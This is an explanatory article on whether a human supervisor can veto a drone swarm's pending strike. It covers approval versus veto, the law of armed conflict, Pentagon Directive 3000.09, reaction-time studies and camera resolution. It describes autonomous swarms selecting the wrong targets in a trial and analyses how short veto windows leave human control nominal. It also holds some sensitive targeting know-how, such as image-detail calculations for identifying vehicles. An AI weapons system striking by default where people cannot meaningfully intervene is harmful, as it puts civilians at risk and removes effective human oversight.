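# What a drone swarm's engagement alert must show for a human to veto it

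## What the alert is and what a veto requires

A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed aircraft that exchange data and divide a task among themselves, so that one person can direct many at once. Several armed forces are developing armed swarms that search an area, pick out enemy vehicles and equipment, and attack them. In a supervised swarm, the software can do all this by itself while a person watches and can step in. The pending-engagement alert is a notice to that person that the swarm will attack a particular target unless someone stops it. The veto window is the time between the alert and the last moment a person can still stop the attack.

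Specialists call this person a human on the loop, because the machine acts by default and the human may intervene. A human in the loop has a stronger position, because the machine waits for approval before acting.

### From detection to strike

Designs differ and armies publish little about them, but the task largely determines the order of the steps. Before launch, a commander sets the search area, the time limit and the kinds of target. Technicians load the rules of engagement, which are the military's orders on when, where and against whom its members may use force. After launch, software marks each patch of the video that may contain an object. A classifier then assigns the object to a category such as "military truck" and attaches a confidence score, a number usually between 0 and 1.

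If the score exceeds a threshold, other programs run further checks. One compares the object's position with the permitted area and with the no-strike list, a database of hospitals, schools and other places that the military may not attack. Another produces a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of harm to civilians and civilian property. A third checks whether the rules of engagement allow an attack on that category of object. If the object passes every check, the swarm assigns one or more drones to it, sends the alert and starts the countdown.

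The category comes first in this chain, and most of the later steps assume it is correct. Every check can therefore work as designed and still allow an attack on the wrong object.

The window for a veto also closes before the explosion. A quadcopter that starts its final run 200 metres out, at an assumed speed of 20 metres a second, arrives in ten seconds. The supervisor has less time than that, because the alert has to reach the screen, the veto has to travel back over the radio, and the drone needs room to turn away. Designers can lengthen the window by sending the alert while the drone is still circling, but this uses more battery and raises the chance that the target moves off or that someone shoots the drone down.

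### What silence does

Approval and veto give the same result when an attentive supervisor sees a mistake in time. They come apart everywhere else.

| Situation when time runs out | Approval | Veto |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor has spotted an error and said no | No strike | No strike |
| Supervisor is still unsure | No strike | Strike |
| Supervisor is looking at another alert | No strike | Strike |
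| Radio link has failed | No strike | Strike, unless the designers programmed the drone to hold |

Suppose, for illustration, that a swarm proposes 100 wrongful attacks. The supervisor recognises 60 as wrong, mistakes 25 for correct ones, and reaches no decision on 15. If attacks need approval, the 25 mistaken for correct ones go ahead, but if they proceed unless vetoed, the 15 undecided ones do too, making 40. The catch rate, the share of wrongful pending engagements that the supervisor vetoes, is 60 per cent in this example, and lapses of attention lower it.

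The same arithmetic explains why a military might want the veto. Suppose the swarm also proposes 1,900 correct attacks, and the supervisor again reaches no decision on 15 per cent of them. Those 285 attacks would be lost if each one needed approval. With a veto they proceed, and correct attacks are lost only through false vetoes, where the supervisor stops them by mistake. A commander who faces many fast targets will notice the 285 lost attacks sooner than the 15 extra wrongful strikes, particularly if nobody checks afterwards what the drones hit.

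*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely operated underwater vehicles, ranks ten levels of automation, from a human who does everything to a computer that decides whether to report what it did. At level 5, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves. At level 6, it selects an action and informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it". At level 7, it does the whole job and reports afterwards.

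Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens restated the scale in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). Their level 6 gives the human "a restricted time to veto before automatic execution", which is a fair description of a swarm's alert but drops the earlier promise of plenty of time. If the window is too short for anyone to use, the system in practice operates at level 7, where the supervisor learns of the attack but cannot affect it.

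### What swarm operators do today

The label "on the loop" is a poor guide to which arrangement a military is using. Around the end of 2022, an American general told reporters that drones built to fly beside fighter jets would keep a human on the loop when they attacked. At the same briefing, another general said that a person would consent before any weapon left the aircraft, which is approval rather than a veto. DefenseScoop's *'Live, live, die'* reported both remarks. The arms company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an "operator on the loop", but Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 analysis, cites a 2023 interview in which Anduril's chief executive described an operator who makes the final call on each target. It is safer to ignore the label and ask what happens if the operator does nothing.

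By that test, the best-documented recent cases are all approval, or something close to it.

In June 2025, Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb used quadcopters to attack airfields deep inside Russia. It was more a coordinated raid than a swarm in the strict sense. According to Just Security, operators picked the final targets on their screens, and software on each drone could then correct the flight path after the radio link failed and set off the charge on impact.

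A demonstration on a Maryland farm followed the same pattern with five drones, according to InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian republication of an August 2026 article by Bloomberg's Katrina Manson. The operator zoomed in on the lead drone's camera picture, marked five spots on the image of an old British tank, flipped up a red safety cover and pressed one button. The drones then flew 200 metres on their own and hit the tank one after another with chalk charges. Auterion, which makes the software, says a human commander currently checks every target its AI finds before a drone may strike. Its chief executive also says the technology can already run the whole process without a person, and that whether to use it that way is a political decision.

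The third case matters most here because the drones selected the targets themselves and got them wrong. In the June 2026 trial of Swarm Forge, a Pentagon competition to develop autonomous swarms, drones had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones in a realistic setting. Some proposed white Chevrolet pickups as targets, though these were civilian and outside the designated operating area. A defence official thought the software had fallen back on earlier training to identify white Toyota Hiluxes in the desert. Human commanders rejected the targets. The official called the arrangement "on the loop" but added that a commander confirms each choice, so the pickups would probably have been safe even if nobody had been paying attention. Under a veto system they would not have had that protection, because an attack goes ahead unless someone stops it.

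Public sources do not show or describe the screen on which the commanders in the Swarm Forge trial caught this error. There is no public record of whether they saw a still image or live video, whether it came with a confidence score, how long they had, or how many correct proposals they had already worked through that day. Public sources at least describe the display used in the Maryland demonstration. Because only the outcome of the Swarm Forge trial is public, it would be a mistake to treat that outcome as evidence that a ten-second alert works.

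None of these cases documents an attacking swarm that strikes unless a human vetoes it. Supervised autonomy is much better established in defence against incoming missiles and aircraft. Scharre (2023), in *NOTEWORTHY*, names the Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot as systems with modes of varying autonomy. But time pressure is already a problem even where a human must approve strikes. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September said human approval may not be enough to secure control, because AI shortens the time available to intervene.

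### What the law asks of the attacker

The main treaty text is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, from 1977. The United States has not ratified it but accepts the basic duties. Distinction means that attackers may aim only at combatants and military objects. Proportionality applies to lawful targets and requires the attacker to hold back if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions apply before and during the attack. Those who plan or decide on it must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must choose means and methods that keep civilian harm low. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the harm to civilians would be excessive.

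These duties fall on people, who must meet most of them before any alert exists. A commander who launches a swarm into a town without good grounds for trusting its classifier there can't repair that decision by giving a sergeant ten seconds to object. The law doesn't require a veto as such, but the alert gives people a chance to notice an error. If the picture on the screen plainly shows a civilian vehicle, the duty to cancel applies at that moment.

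The word "feasible" also bears on the length of the window. When a missile is seconds from a ship, nobody can feasibly take a longer look. There is usually more time when the target is a truck on a road, since a drone could often circle once more. If a designer chose a ten-second window for convenience, an attacker will find it hard to argue that the situation allowed no further verification.

### What the Pentagon requires of the display

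The central requirement of the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that this does not require manual control or a human in the loop. A person can assess the surroundings, decide to deploy the weapon, and then let it operate autonomously.

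The directive classes weapons that a human can veto as "operator-supervised." DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported that operators can override such a system, but it needs no further input from them to select and engage a target. Some of these systems are exempt from the special review by senior officials, mainly those that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects rather than people. A swarm that hunts trucks across a district and strikes unless a human vetoes would not normally fit those exemptions, so it would need senior approval before formal development and again before fielding.

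On the interface itself the directive is short. So that operators can make "informed and appropriate decisions", the display and controls must:

- be readily understandable to trained operators, for example by making clear which actions fall to the operator and which to the system;
- provide "transparent feedback on system status";
- provide clear procedures for switching system functions on and off.

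The superseded text, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), did not include the example in the first item. That example is the most useful clause for a veto, because a supervisor who wrongly believes that the swarm is waiting for permission will let an attack through by accident. A separate paragraph calls for technologies and data sources that "relevant personnel" can understand, audit and explain. Engineers who study the logs a week later, too late for a veto, could meet that requirement.

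Another provision is hard to reconcile with letting a weapon strike when the operator doesn't respond. A system that cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended must end the engagement or get more input from the operator. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, notes that the geographic limit was added in 2023. The requirement helps only when the software can tell that it has reached a limit, and it may not be able to tell if it has confidently misclassified what it sees.

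The interface paragraph sets no minimum time to respond and does not mention a picture of the target, a confidence score or a civilian harm estimate. Battery level, radio strength and "weapon armed" are all system status, and a display could show them accurately without giving the supervisor any evidence about the truck.

This wording may change. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by about 3 September, and a review every year after that. The memorandum calls for military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action. Also in June, Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defence secretary with concerns about a rapid update, and asked what would limit the risks if the update curtailed commanders' and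 operators' ability to exercise judgment. As of early December, no public report of a revised text can be found, so the 2023 version remains the latest public one.

Congress may go further. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a defence bill that a Senate committee finished drafting on 10 June would require means to intervene or terminate, "adequate monitoring data" for the people in control, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. The bill is a committee draft, not law, but its requirements move beyond the machine's state towards the information a person would need to disagree with the machine. How much they would help depends on what "adequate" means in a ten-second window.

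### What a useful alert must do

The law determines what the alert is for, and the way the veto works determines how long a person has to respond. A useful alert lets that person find an error before the time to veto runs out, using evidence that does not come entirely from the machine's own conclusion.

The requirement about evidence is the easiest one to miss. A supervisor reading an alert is trying to judge whether the swarm is right or wrong, so a line on the display helps only if it is more likely to appear in one case than in the other. After reading a line, the supervisor's odds that the attack is wrongful equal the earlier odds multiplied by a ratio, which is how often that line appears when the swarm is wrong divided by how often it appears when the swarm is right. If the swarm sends an alert only after every check has passed, the line "all checks passed" appears on every alert,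 rightful or wrongful, so the ratio is exactly 1 and the odds do not change. The checks may have filtered out bad targets earlier, but reporting them to the supervisor adds nothing to what the arrival of the alert already implied.

An invented case, the truck example, makes this concrete. A swarm is searching a rural district for rocket launchers, and the supervisor receives this alert along with a small aerial picture of the vehicle:

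| Line on the alert (invented) | Content |
|---|---|
| Target | Light truck, classed as rocket launcher |
| Confidence score | 0.92 |
| Expected civilian harm | None |
| Location | Inside permitted area |
| Rules-of-engagement checks | All passed |
| Time to veto | 10 seconds |

The truck is in fact civilian, and it is carrying pipes.

Five lines of the alert favour the attack, but all except the location line depend on a single finding, the classifier's label of the truck as a rocket launcher. The score is the number the classifier gave its own label. The civilian harm estimate is "none" because the software counted the driver as part of a rocket crew and found nobody else nearby. The rules-of-engagement checks passed because rocket launchers are on the list of permitted targets. If the label is wrong, these lines are wrong too. The location is correct whatever the truck is, but it doesn't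 help establish whether the tubes on the back are launch tubes or plumbing pipes.

An alert for a real rocket launcher could match this one word for word. Vetoing every such alert would save the driver but also spare every real launcher, while vetoing none would let the swarm attack the driver along with the launchers. To tell the two trucks apart, the supervisor needs information that differs between them. The picture might provide it, if it is sharp enough and shows the right side of the vehicle. A record of where the truck has been for the past half hour might also help, as might a report from outside the swarm that a crew is laying a water main nearby. The supervisor has to notice, understand and act on this information within the ten seconds.

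## What a person can take in within seconds

In the truck example, the supervisor has ten seconds to notice the alert, turn to it, look at the picture, read the lines, decide, and press a button if the answer is no. Some of these steps take time but give the supervisor no information about the truck.

### A time budget for one alert

Much of the research on this kind of interruption concerns drivers of automated cars, who may be reading or resting when the car tells them to take over. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, cite a simulator experiment in which drivers took an average of half a second to look up after such a warning and 1.5 seconds to put their hands on the wheel. Unlike a driver, who has only one road to look at, a swarm supervisor has to find the right alert on a screen that may show many drones. If noticing the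 alert and turning to it takes two seconds, and reaching for the veto button and pressing it takes one, seven seconds remain.

Adults silently read plain prose at about four words a second. At that pace, the supervisor can read 28 words in seven seconds if they look at nothing else. The truck alert has 27 words, counting the labels and treating "rules-of-engagement" as one word. Reading it from top to bottom leaves a quarter of a second for the picture, the only part of the alert that could show the pipes.

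With practice, a supervisor would stop reading the labels and go straight to the 15 words that follow them.

| Step | Reading every word | Skipping the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the alert and turning to it (assumed) | 2 s | 2 s |
| Reading at four words a second | 6.75 s | 3.75 s |
| Pressing the veto button (assumed) | 1 s | 1 s |
| Left for the picture and the decision | 0.25 s | 3.25 s |

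The eye takes in a picture through a series of short stops called fixations. Lu and colleagues counted only glances of 200 milliseconds or more, because a typical fixation lasts about that long. A supervisor who reads every word therefore gets one fixation on the picture. In an experiment that Lu and colleagues cite, radiologists who saw an X-ray for a quarter of a second spotted 70 per cent of obvious cancers but only 30 per cent of subtle ones. When they could look for as long as they liked, they spotted 74 per cent of the subtle ones. Pipes on a truck, seen from above and next to the words "rocket launcher", are probably closer to the subtle case.

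A supervisor who skips the labels has 3.25 seconds to look at the picture and decide. In *Take over!* (Lu, Happee and de Winter, 2020), people took 2.06 seconds on average to pick one of four responses on a screen. Part of that was the physical act of choosing, which the budget already includes, so it is fair to subtract only one more second for the decision. That leaves a little over two seconds for the picture, or about eleven fixations.

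People vary widely around such averages. In a study by Eriksson and Stanton, reported in Claims Journal (2017), drivers took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds to take over when nothing was urgent. Drivers who were busy with something else took longer. Eriksson and Stanton advised designers to allow for the whole range of drivers, not just the typical one. If a supervisor takes five seconds to notice the truck alert instead of two, they have only a quarter of a second left for the picture, even if they skip the labels.

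A supervisor does not have enough time to read two alerts that arrive at once. Even if the supervisor notices both in the same two seconds and reserves one second for each veto, only six seconds remain, and reading the text of both takes 7.5 seconds.

### How quickly people grasp a scene

In the 2017 experiment, Lu and colleagues tested how viewing time affects how much people take in. The 34 participants, all licensed drivers in their twenties or slightly older, watched animated clips of a three-lane road from the driver's seat. Each saw 24 clips lasting 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds, with four or six other cars nearby. After each clip, they placed the cars on a view of the road from above and marked whether each was slower than their own car, faster, or moving at the same speed.

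People knew which lane the cars were in about as well after 3 seconds as after 20. They stopped getting better at counting the cars at about 7 seconds and at placing them at about 12, but their judgements of relative speed were still improving between 12 and 20 seconds. The researchers attribute this to people having to find the cars before they can watch how they move. A supervisor will probably also locate the truck quickly but take longer to see what it is doing, which might distinguish a plumber from a rocket crew.

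These timings were measured under favorable conditions. Participants looked at a crosshair for five seconds before each clip, so they lost no time noticing that something had started. They had no other task, and they came from an engineering university, where people tend to have good spatial skills. The researchers warn that real drivers may need longer, and they decline to recommend a general warning time because the time needed depends so much on how complicated the traffic is. They also found that participants who felt short of time did not do noticeably worse than the others, so asking supervisors whether a veto window feels long enough may be a poor way to set it.

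In the 2020 experiment, the 32 participants also had to decide whether to carry on, steer left, steer right or only brake. Some clips ended with a stationary car straight ahead. After 3 to 9 seconds of viewing, participants chose correctly about 95 per cent of the time when there was no hazard, but only 75 to 80 per cent when there was one. One second was too short for either kind of clip. Watching for more than three seconds did little to improve choices in the hazardous clips, probably because the cars blocking an escape route became apparent only at the end.

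Participants who best remembered the number and positions of the cars did not make better decisions. Those who judged the cars' speeds well decided somewhat better, but the correlation of 0.43 comes from only 32 people. In the clips where a car blocked the left lane and the correct response was to steer right, 31 per cent of those who answered correctly did not place that car afterwards. They may have forgotten it within seconds, or decided without fully registering it. Either way, how long people need to learn a scene's layout is a poor measure of how long they need to act well on it.

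Unsure drivers in the experiment tended to brake. When the only way out was to the left, 23 of the 26 wrong choices were "brake only", which at least softens a crash. A swarm supervisor can similarly veto when in doubt, but this produces a false veto whenever the swarm was right. Vetoing also requires the supervisor to act. In 21 of the experiment's 896 trials, participants chose nothing within the five-second limit, and under a veto system each of those trials would have ended in a strike.

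### What a short limit does to the use of advice

Experiments on automated advice match a swarm supervisor's task more closely than these driving clips do. The supervisor sees the picture along with the system's identification of what is in it, which a driver in the clips does not have.

In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* (Tatasciore and Loft, 2024), people assigned uninhabited vehicles to missions by accepting or rejecting a program's recommendation. In a version of the task described in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), participants compare two vehicles on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover them, then adjust for the importance of each factor and for conditions along the route.

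In the timed experiment, participants decided after either 25 or 12 seconds. With 12 seconds, they used the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload. A more transparent display, which gave more of the reasoning behind the advice, improved accuracy overall but did not offset the harm from the shorter limit. Explanations take time to read, so adding them is not an easy fix for a short window. Even the 12-second limit was two seconds longer than the whole truck window. The experiment doesn't establish 12 seconds as a threshold for drone strikes, though, because participants weighed fuel against travel time, which is a different task from looking at a vehicle.

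Rieger and Manzey (2020) used shorter limits and a more visual task. Their participants inspected X-rays of luggage for 4.5 or 9 seconds, alone, with a highly reliable aid, or with a less reliable one. In one experiment, the aid gave its advice before people inspected the image, and the shorter limit worsened performance whether or not they had an aid. In the other, the advice came after they had inspected the image, and the shorter limit worsened performance only for those who worked without an aid.

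The truck alert shows the machine's label beside the picture from the start, which is the less favourable order. A designer could show the picture alone for two seconds and then add the label. That would probably help, but the luggage result is weaker support for it than it appears. If an aid is usually right, people who look hurriedly can keep up their average score by following its advice. That average can hide how they perform when the advice is wrong, which is when the veto is needed.

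In both luggage experiments, people working with the aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone. If the same happened with a swarm, supervisors would stop more correct attacks than wrongful ones. An army might still accept this, since it can often find a real launcher again and cannot bring back a driver killed by mistake. But it should not assume that adding a hurried person makes the system more accurate.

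In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, accuracy fell from 90.4 per cent under low time pressure to 83.7 per cent under high time pressure, mostly because people missed items that were there. Accuracy dropped by 9.4 points when the bag contained a target item and by only 4.0 points when it did not. If a swarm supervisor misses a sign that the machine is wrong, the strike goes ahead. Hu et al. (2024) found that shorter countdowns made people search faster, less accurately and with more fatigue, so a visible countdown may add to the strain over a long shift.

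### The proposal for a five-second minimum

In April 2026 the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon makes a lethal attack. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, but would have to notify Congress. Defensive systems that must act without delay would be exempt. ARI would also require certification before purchase, including a record of how each system is known to fail.

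ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, an essay that explains the five-second default, gives examples of systems that would be exempt, including equipment that protects vehicles by destroying incoming anti-tank missiles within milliseconds and guns that intercept rockets and mortar rounds. The default would cover attacks on people and vehicles when time is less critical. It would normally apply to a swarm hunting trucks unless a commander obtained a waiver.

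ARI's main argument, that training and a good display cannot help someone who has no time to use them, is sound but limited. The group also worries that a long delay would give an advantage to opponents who accept none, but it considers five seconds short enough that the disadvantage would be small. It proposes five seconds as a minimum, which commanders could raise where there are many civilians or the target is ambiguous.

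Five seconds is too short to read the whole truck alert, which has 15 words even without its labels. After two seconds for noticing and one for acting, the supervisor has two left, enough to read eight words but not to look at a picture as well. A supervisor who looked up as fast as the drivers in the simulator would have 3.5 seconds, enough for 14 words.

The rule also leaves open what happens if the operator doesn't respond. ARI says the rule would make semi-autonomous operation the default, which it defines as the weapon waiting for approval. But the requirement itself is a length of time, and a law that set only a minimum delay would allow a swarm to strike after five seconds without a response.

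#### Where the number comes from

According to ARI, people need at least about three seconds to build minimal awareness of a situation. Their awareness keeps improving until about seven seconds, then improves more slowly. The policy paper cites the 2017 driving experiment and a 2011 Canadian military report on telling friend from foe.

The seven-second figure matches only the point when drivers stopped getting better at counting the cars. Their judgement of the cars' positions improved until about 12 seconds, and their judgement of speed was still improving at 20 seconds.

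The three-second figure is harder to trace. Lu and colleagues mention a small pilot study in which seven people pressed a key once they had seen enough to feel safe taking over. The shortest time was three seconds, but people generally found 12 sufficient. In the main experiment, lane errors also stopped falling at three seconds, which suggests that people had learned something useful by then. Neither result shows that awareness is impossible in less time, and the pilot, if anything, supports a window longer than five seconds.

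For the upper end, ARI relies on research in which soldiers found it harder to identify who was who when position updates arrived about ten seconds late. Those soldiers were working from outdated information. A supervisor who watches live video for ten seconds has current information throughout, so the research does not show that taking ten seconds to think is harmful.

ARI's own historical example is hard to reconcile with its five-second minimum. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet. The operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact, which ARI considers too short for a trained operator to override the system. If so, five seconds would hardly be enough. ARI concedes that the case does not prove five seconds would have prevented the shootdown, and says only that a minimum could make a solution possible.

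Other driving research gives better support for five seconds. Lu and colleagues describe a simulator study in which few drivers got through a hazardous situation safely with two seconds' warning, while those with five or eight did considerably better. But drivers need longer when the hazard is hard to see. Samuel, Borowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, gave drivers 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a hidden hazard. They needed at least eight to detect a possible pedestrian as accurately as drivers who had been in control all along. A civilian truck that a machine has labelled a launcher is more like that hidden hazard than an obstacle in plain view.

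A five-second minimum is therefore defensible because it rules out windows of one or two seconds. But the evidence for it gives no reason to think five seconds is long enough to catch an error like the one in the truck example.

### Recognising a truck and judging an attack

ARI calls drivers "a close civilian analog" for weapon operators but notes that research on the subject is limited. The comparison holds best for the physical steps. Looking up, finding the right place on a display and pressing a control should take roughly as long in a command post as in a car. The supervisor's task is easier in some ways, since the alert points to one object and the supervisor does not face an imminent crash.

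The comparison with drivers holds less well for the judgement. Drivers can see most of what they need to know, such as whether the lane is clear. They also have years of practice at reading roads, and they soon find out when they are wrong. The supervisor may never have seen this district, the deciding fact may lie outside the picture, and perhaps nobody will ever check what the drone hit. Direct tests are scarce. Even in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, where Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) gave 36 cadets and officers 4 or 15 seconds to decide on each simulated drone strike, the participants chose whether to launch an attack, not whether to stop one.

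Lu and colleagues cite evidence that people can get the gist of a scene after seeing it for 20 milliseconds. In the truck example, one glance is enough to recognise a light truck on a country road with long tubes on the back. That description is correct, but it fits the machine's label just as well.

To judge the attack, a person needs evidence that distinguishes a plumber's truck from a launcher, and most of it is slow to get. Checking whether the tubes are strapped flat or mounted on a frame could take a second or two if the picture is good. Retracing the truck's route means opening a map or replaying video, and calling another unit about the water main will take longer than the time allowed for a veto.

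Haste may also narrow what people look at. When clips in the 2020 driving experiment lasted only one second and a car stood in the way, Lu and colleagues found that 10 per cent of participants were looking in the rear-view mirror at the end, compared with 48 per cent when the road was clear. The obstacle held their attention, and a hurried supervisor might likewise stare at the truck and miss the people digging a trench beside the road, though nobody can confidently infer that from a driving task.

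A single number of seconds is therefore hard to defend for every target. Recognising a tank in an open field mostly settles whether the attack is lawful, but recognising the truck settles almost nothing. In two seconds a supervisor can often tell whether a target needs a longer look, even without time to judge whether the attack is lawful. A control that sends the drone round for another circuit would let the supervisor act on that judgement.

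## The target image

Whether the supervisor can see pipes in the picture depends on the drone's camera and on what happens to the picture on its way to the screen.

### From sensor to screen

Each pixel in a digital camera's image records a single colour for the patch of the scene it covers. An ordinary camera might have 1,920 pixels across a view about 27 degrees wide. Each pixel would then cover a patch 25 centimetres across at a distance of one kilometre, or 5 centimetres across at 200 metres. Anything much smaller than that patch blends into its surroundings, and enlarging the picture later does not recover the detail.

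The drone then compresses the video so that a radio link can carry it, which removes fine detail. *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria* (Sjaardema, Smith and Birch, 2015), a review of research on how well people spot objects in images, explains that researchers have modelled this loss partly as extra blur. It describes a 1981 test in which Air Force photo interpreters judged 250 military scenes. Adding blur to a grainy picture hurt their judgements far more than adding grain to a blurry one. Software can't easily make up for the loss. In a 2008 study, boosting the contrast did not significantly improve recognition, perhaps because the important features were never sharp enough.

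The alert may shrink the picture again. If it has room for an image 300 pixels wide and the software squeezes the whole frame into that space, each pixel covers 32 centimetres at a distance of 200 metres. The supervisor then sees less detail than the camera would have recorded from a kilometre away. Cropping the frame to its middle 300 pixels keeps the detail, but the picture then covers an area only 15 metres wide.

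All this processing takes time, and a still picture keeps ageing while the supervisor looks at it. If the picture is three seconds old when the alert appears, it is 13 seconds old by the end of the ten-second window, and a child at walking pace could have covered 18 metres in that time. A line giving the picture's age would at least warn the supervisor of this.

### Detecting, recognising and identifying

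Engineers who design military cameras distinguish between detecting, recognizing and identifying an object in an image. *Target Acquisition Performance Modeling of Infrared Imaging Systems* (Ratches, Vollmerhausen and Driggers, 2001) defines detection as telling an object of possible military interest from its background. Recognition means naming the object's class, such as truck or tank. Identification means naming the member of the class, such as a particular model of tank.

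In 1958 John Johnson, a scientist at a US Army night-vision laboratory, measured how much detail each task requires. His volunteers viewed military targets and striped test patterns through the same equipment. He found the finest stripes they could make out, then worked out how many pairs of dark and light stripes of that size would fit across the target's smallest important dimension, usually the height of a vehicle or the width of a person. Each pair is called a cycle, and a digital picture needs at least two pixels to show it.

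The Johnson criteria are the numbers of cycles at which observers succeed half the time: about 1 for detection, 4 for recognition and 6.4 for identification. The number of cycles across a target is

N = f × H ÷ R

where H is the target's critical dimension in metres, R is the distance in kilometres, and f is the number of cycles the viewer can resolve per milliradian, the angle that a one-metre object fills at one kilometre. The invented camera has four pixels per milliradian, so f is at best 2. If the truck is two metres high and the drone sees it from the side, N is 4 at one kilometre and 20 at 200 metres.

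A later formula, which Sjaardema and colleagues reproduce, converts the number of cycles, N, into a probability of success. The probability is xᴱ ÷ (1 + xᴱ), where x is N divided by the number of cycles needed for a 50 per cent chance, and E = 2.7 + 0.7x.

| | Truck at 1,000 m | Truck at 200 m |
|---|---|---|
| Height in the picture | 8 pixels (4 cycles) | 40 pixels (20 cycles) |
| Chance of detecting an object | Over 99% | Over 99% |
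| Chance of recognising a truck | 50% | Over 99% |
| Chance of identifying the model | 19% | Over 99% |
| Time to impact at 20 m/s | 50 s | 10 s |

A 50 per cent chance of recognising a truck is a poor basis for a strike. According to Leachtenauer, who reviewed models based on Johnson's work, a 90 per cent chance takes 1.75 times as many cycles. The drone would have to come within about 570 metres to resolve that many.

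These percentages are optimistic for a supervisor in a hurry. Johnson used targets that stood out well from their background, and the basic model assumes that viewers have unlimited time. Ratches and colleagues note that observers in the field trials behind later versions were told to answer only when they were very confident. The formula also describes the performance of groups, and individual scores in one 1969 experiment with letters and numbers ranged from 50 to 97 per cent. The standard thresholds may not suit civilian traffic. In *Urban vehicle cycle criteria for identification*, Devitt, Hixson and colleagues (2005) measured separate thresholds for vehicles common in cities.

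A bigger problem is that "identification" in Johnson's sense falls well short of positive identification, the standard of certainty that an object is a lawful target. A plumber and a rocket crew can drive the same model of truck. At 200 metres the supervisor could name the model almost every time and still not know whether the tubes on it are for plumbing or for firing rockets.

### The detail that matters

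Experiments with military vehicles also suggest that counting cycles across the whole object can mislead. Sjaardema and colleagues describe a 1996 study in which observers' success depended more on whether they could see certain critical features than on the target's size or distance. In 2003 another researcher found that people had more trouble telling tanks apart without their fuel drums, raised radars and other identifying features.

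Suppose the feature that distinguishes a launcher from a truck carrying pipes is a hinged mount under the tubes, 24 centimetres across. The nearest available guide comes from tests with handheld objects. In *Infrared detection, recognition and identification of handheld objects*, Adomeit (2012) showed thermal images to 17 observers and proposed 2.5 cycles for detection, 3.5 for recognition and 5 for identification, across an object the same size as the mount. The values are preliminary, and the observers had unlimited time.

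From one kilometre, the mount would fill about one pixel. From 200 metres it would fill just under five pixels, or 2.4 cycles, slightly too few even to detect it reliably. The drone would have to fly to within 96 metres before the picture met the standard for identifying the mount. At 20 metres a second, the drone would then be 4.8 seconds from impact.

### A picture that sharpens as the drone approaches

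*Demonstrating Performance Benefits of Human-Swarm Teaming* (Hunt, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated search-and-rescue game with this trade-off between clarity and time. Five drones divide up 12 places where there may be a casualty. As a drone flies towards one of them, a window opens with a coarse camera picture that sharpens as the drone gets closer. The user can press "Casualty" or "No Casualty" as soon as the picture seems clear enough, which may save the drone a wasted trip.

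The score is the number of classifications per minute multiplied by their accuracy. A user who makes six a minute with 70 per cent accuracy scores 4.2, which is higher than the 3.8 for a user who makes four a minute with 95 per cent accuracy. This may be sensible for a search in which a drone can visit many places, but it would be a bad way to score vetoes, because saving a few seconds does not make up for a wrongful strike.

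Hunt and colleagues expect people to outperform the swarm working alone, but their paper reports no results from users. The paper is useful here for its design and as a comparison with armed drones. A rescue user who can't decide loses little by waiting, because the drone keeps flying and shows whether anyone is there. An armed drone also keeps flying while a supervisor with a veto waits for a clearer picture, so the supervisor gets the clearest picture of the truck just before the explosion.

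A better lens would solve much of this problem. With a tenfold optical zoom, the hypothetical camera would show the mount from one kilometre in as much detail as it otherwise would from 100 metres, with 50 seconds left instead of five. However, the whole frame would then cover a strip of ground only 48 metres wide, and haze and vibration would remove some of the extra detail. A swarm loses most of the zoom's benefit if it alerts its supervisor at the start of the final run instead of while the drone is still circling.

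### Choosing the view

If a child is 30 metres from the truck, the supervisor needs a wide view rather than a close-up, and must find the child without a box marking the spot. US Army researchers built a model of this kind of search in 1978. In Sjaardema and colleagues' version, finding an object takes an average of 6.8 seconds when the picture has just enough detail for a 50 per cent chance of detecting it. The time falls in proportion as detail increases.

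Suppose the bystander is half a metre wide, the alert shows the whole frame at full size, and the supervisor has two seconds to look at it. The model gives a 13 per cent chance of finding that person from one kilometre and a 77 per cent chance from 200 metres. The chance at 200 metres drops to about 42 per cent if the scene is so cluttered that detection takes 2.5 cycles instead of one, as an experiment from 1983 found it can. A wide picture is therefore a weak safeguard for bystanders unless the software also marks every person it finds, and the supervisor would still have to look for anyone it missed.

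Some things are easier to see in video than in a still image. Sjaardema and colleagues report a traditional rule that a moving target needs only two thirds of the detail that a stationary one does. Video can also show behaviour, such as the crew climbing out and walking away with their hands up, in which case the law forbids attacking them. In a still photograph, a raised arm could equally be reaching for a strap. From directly overhead, a raised arm may hardly show.

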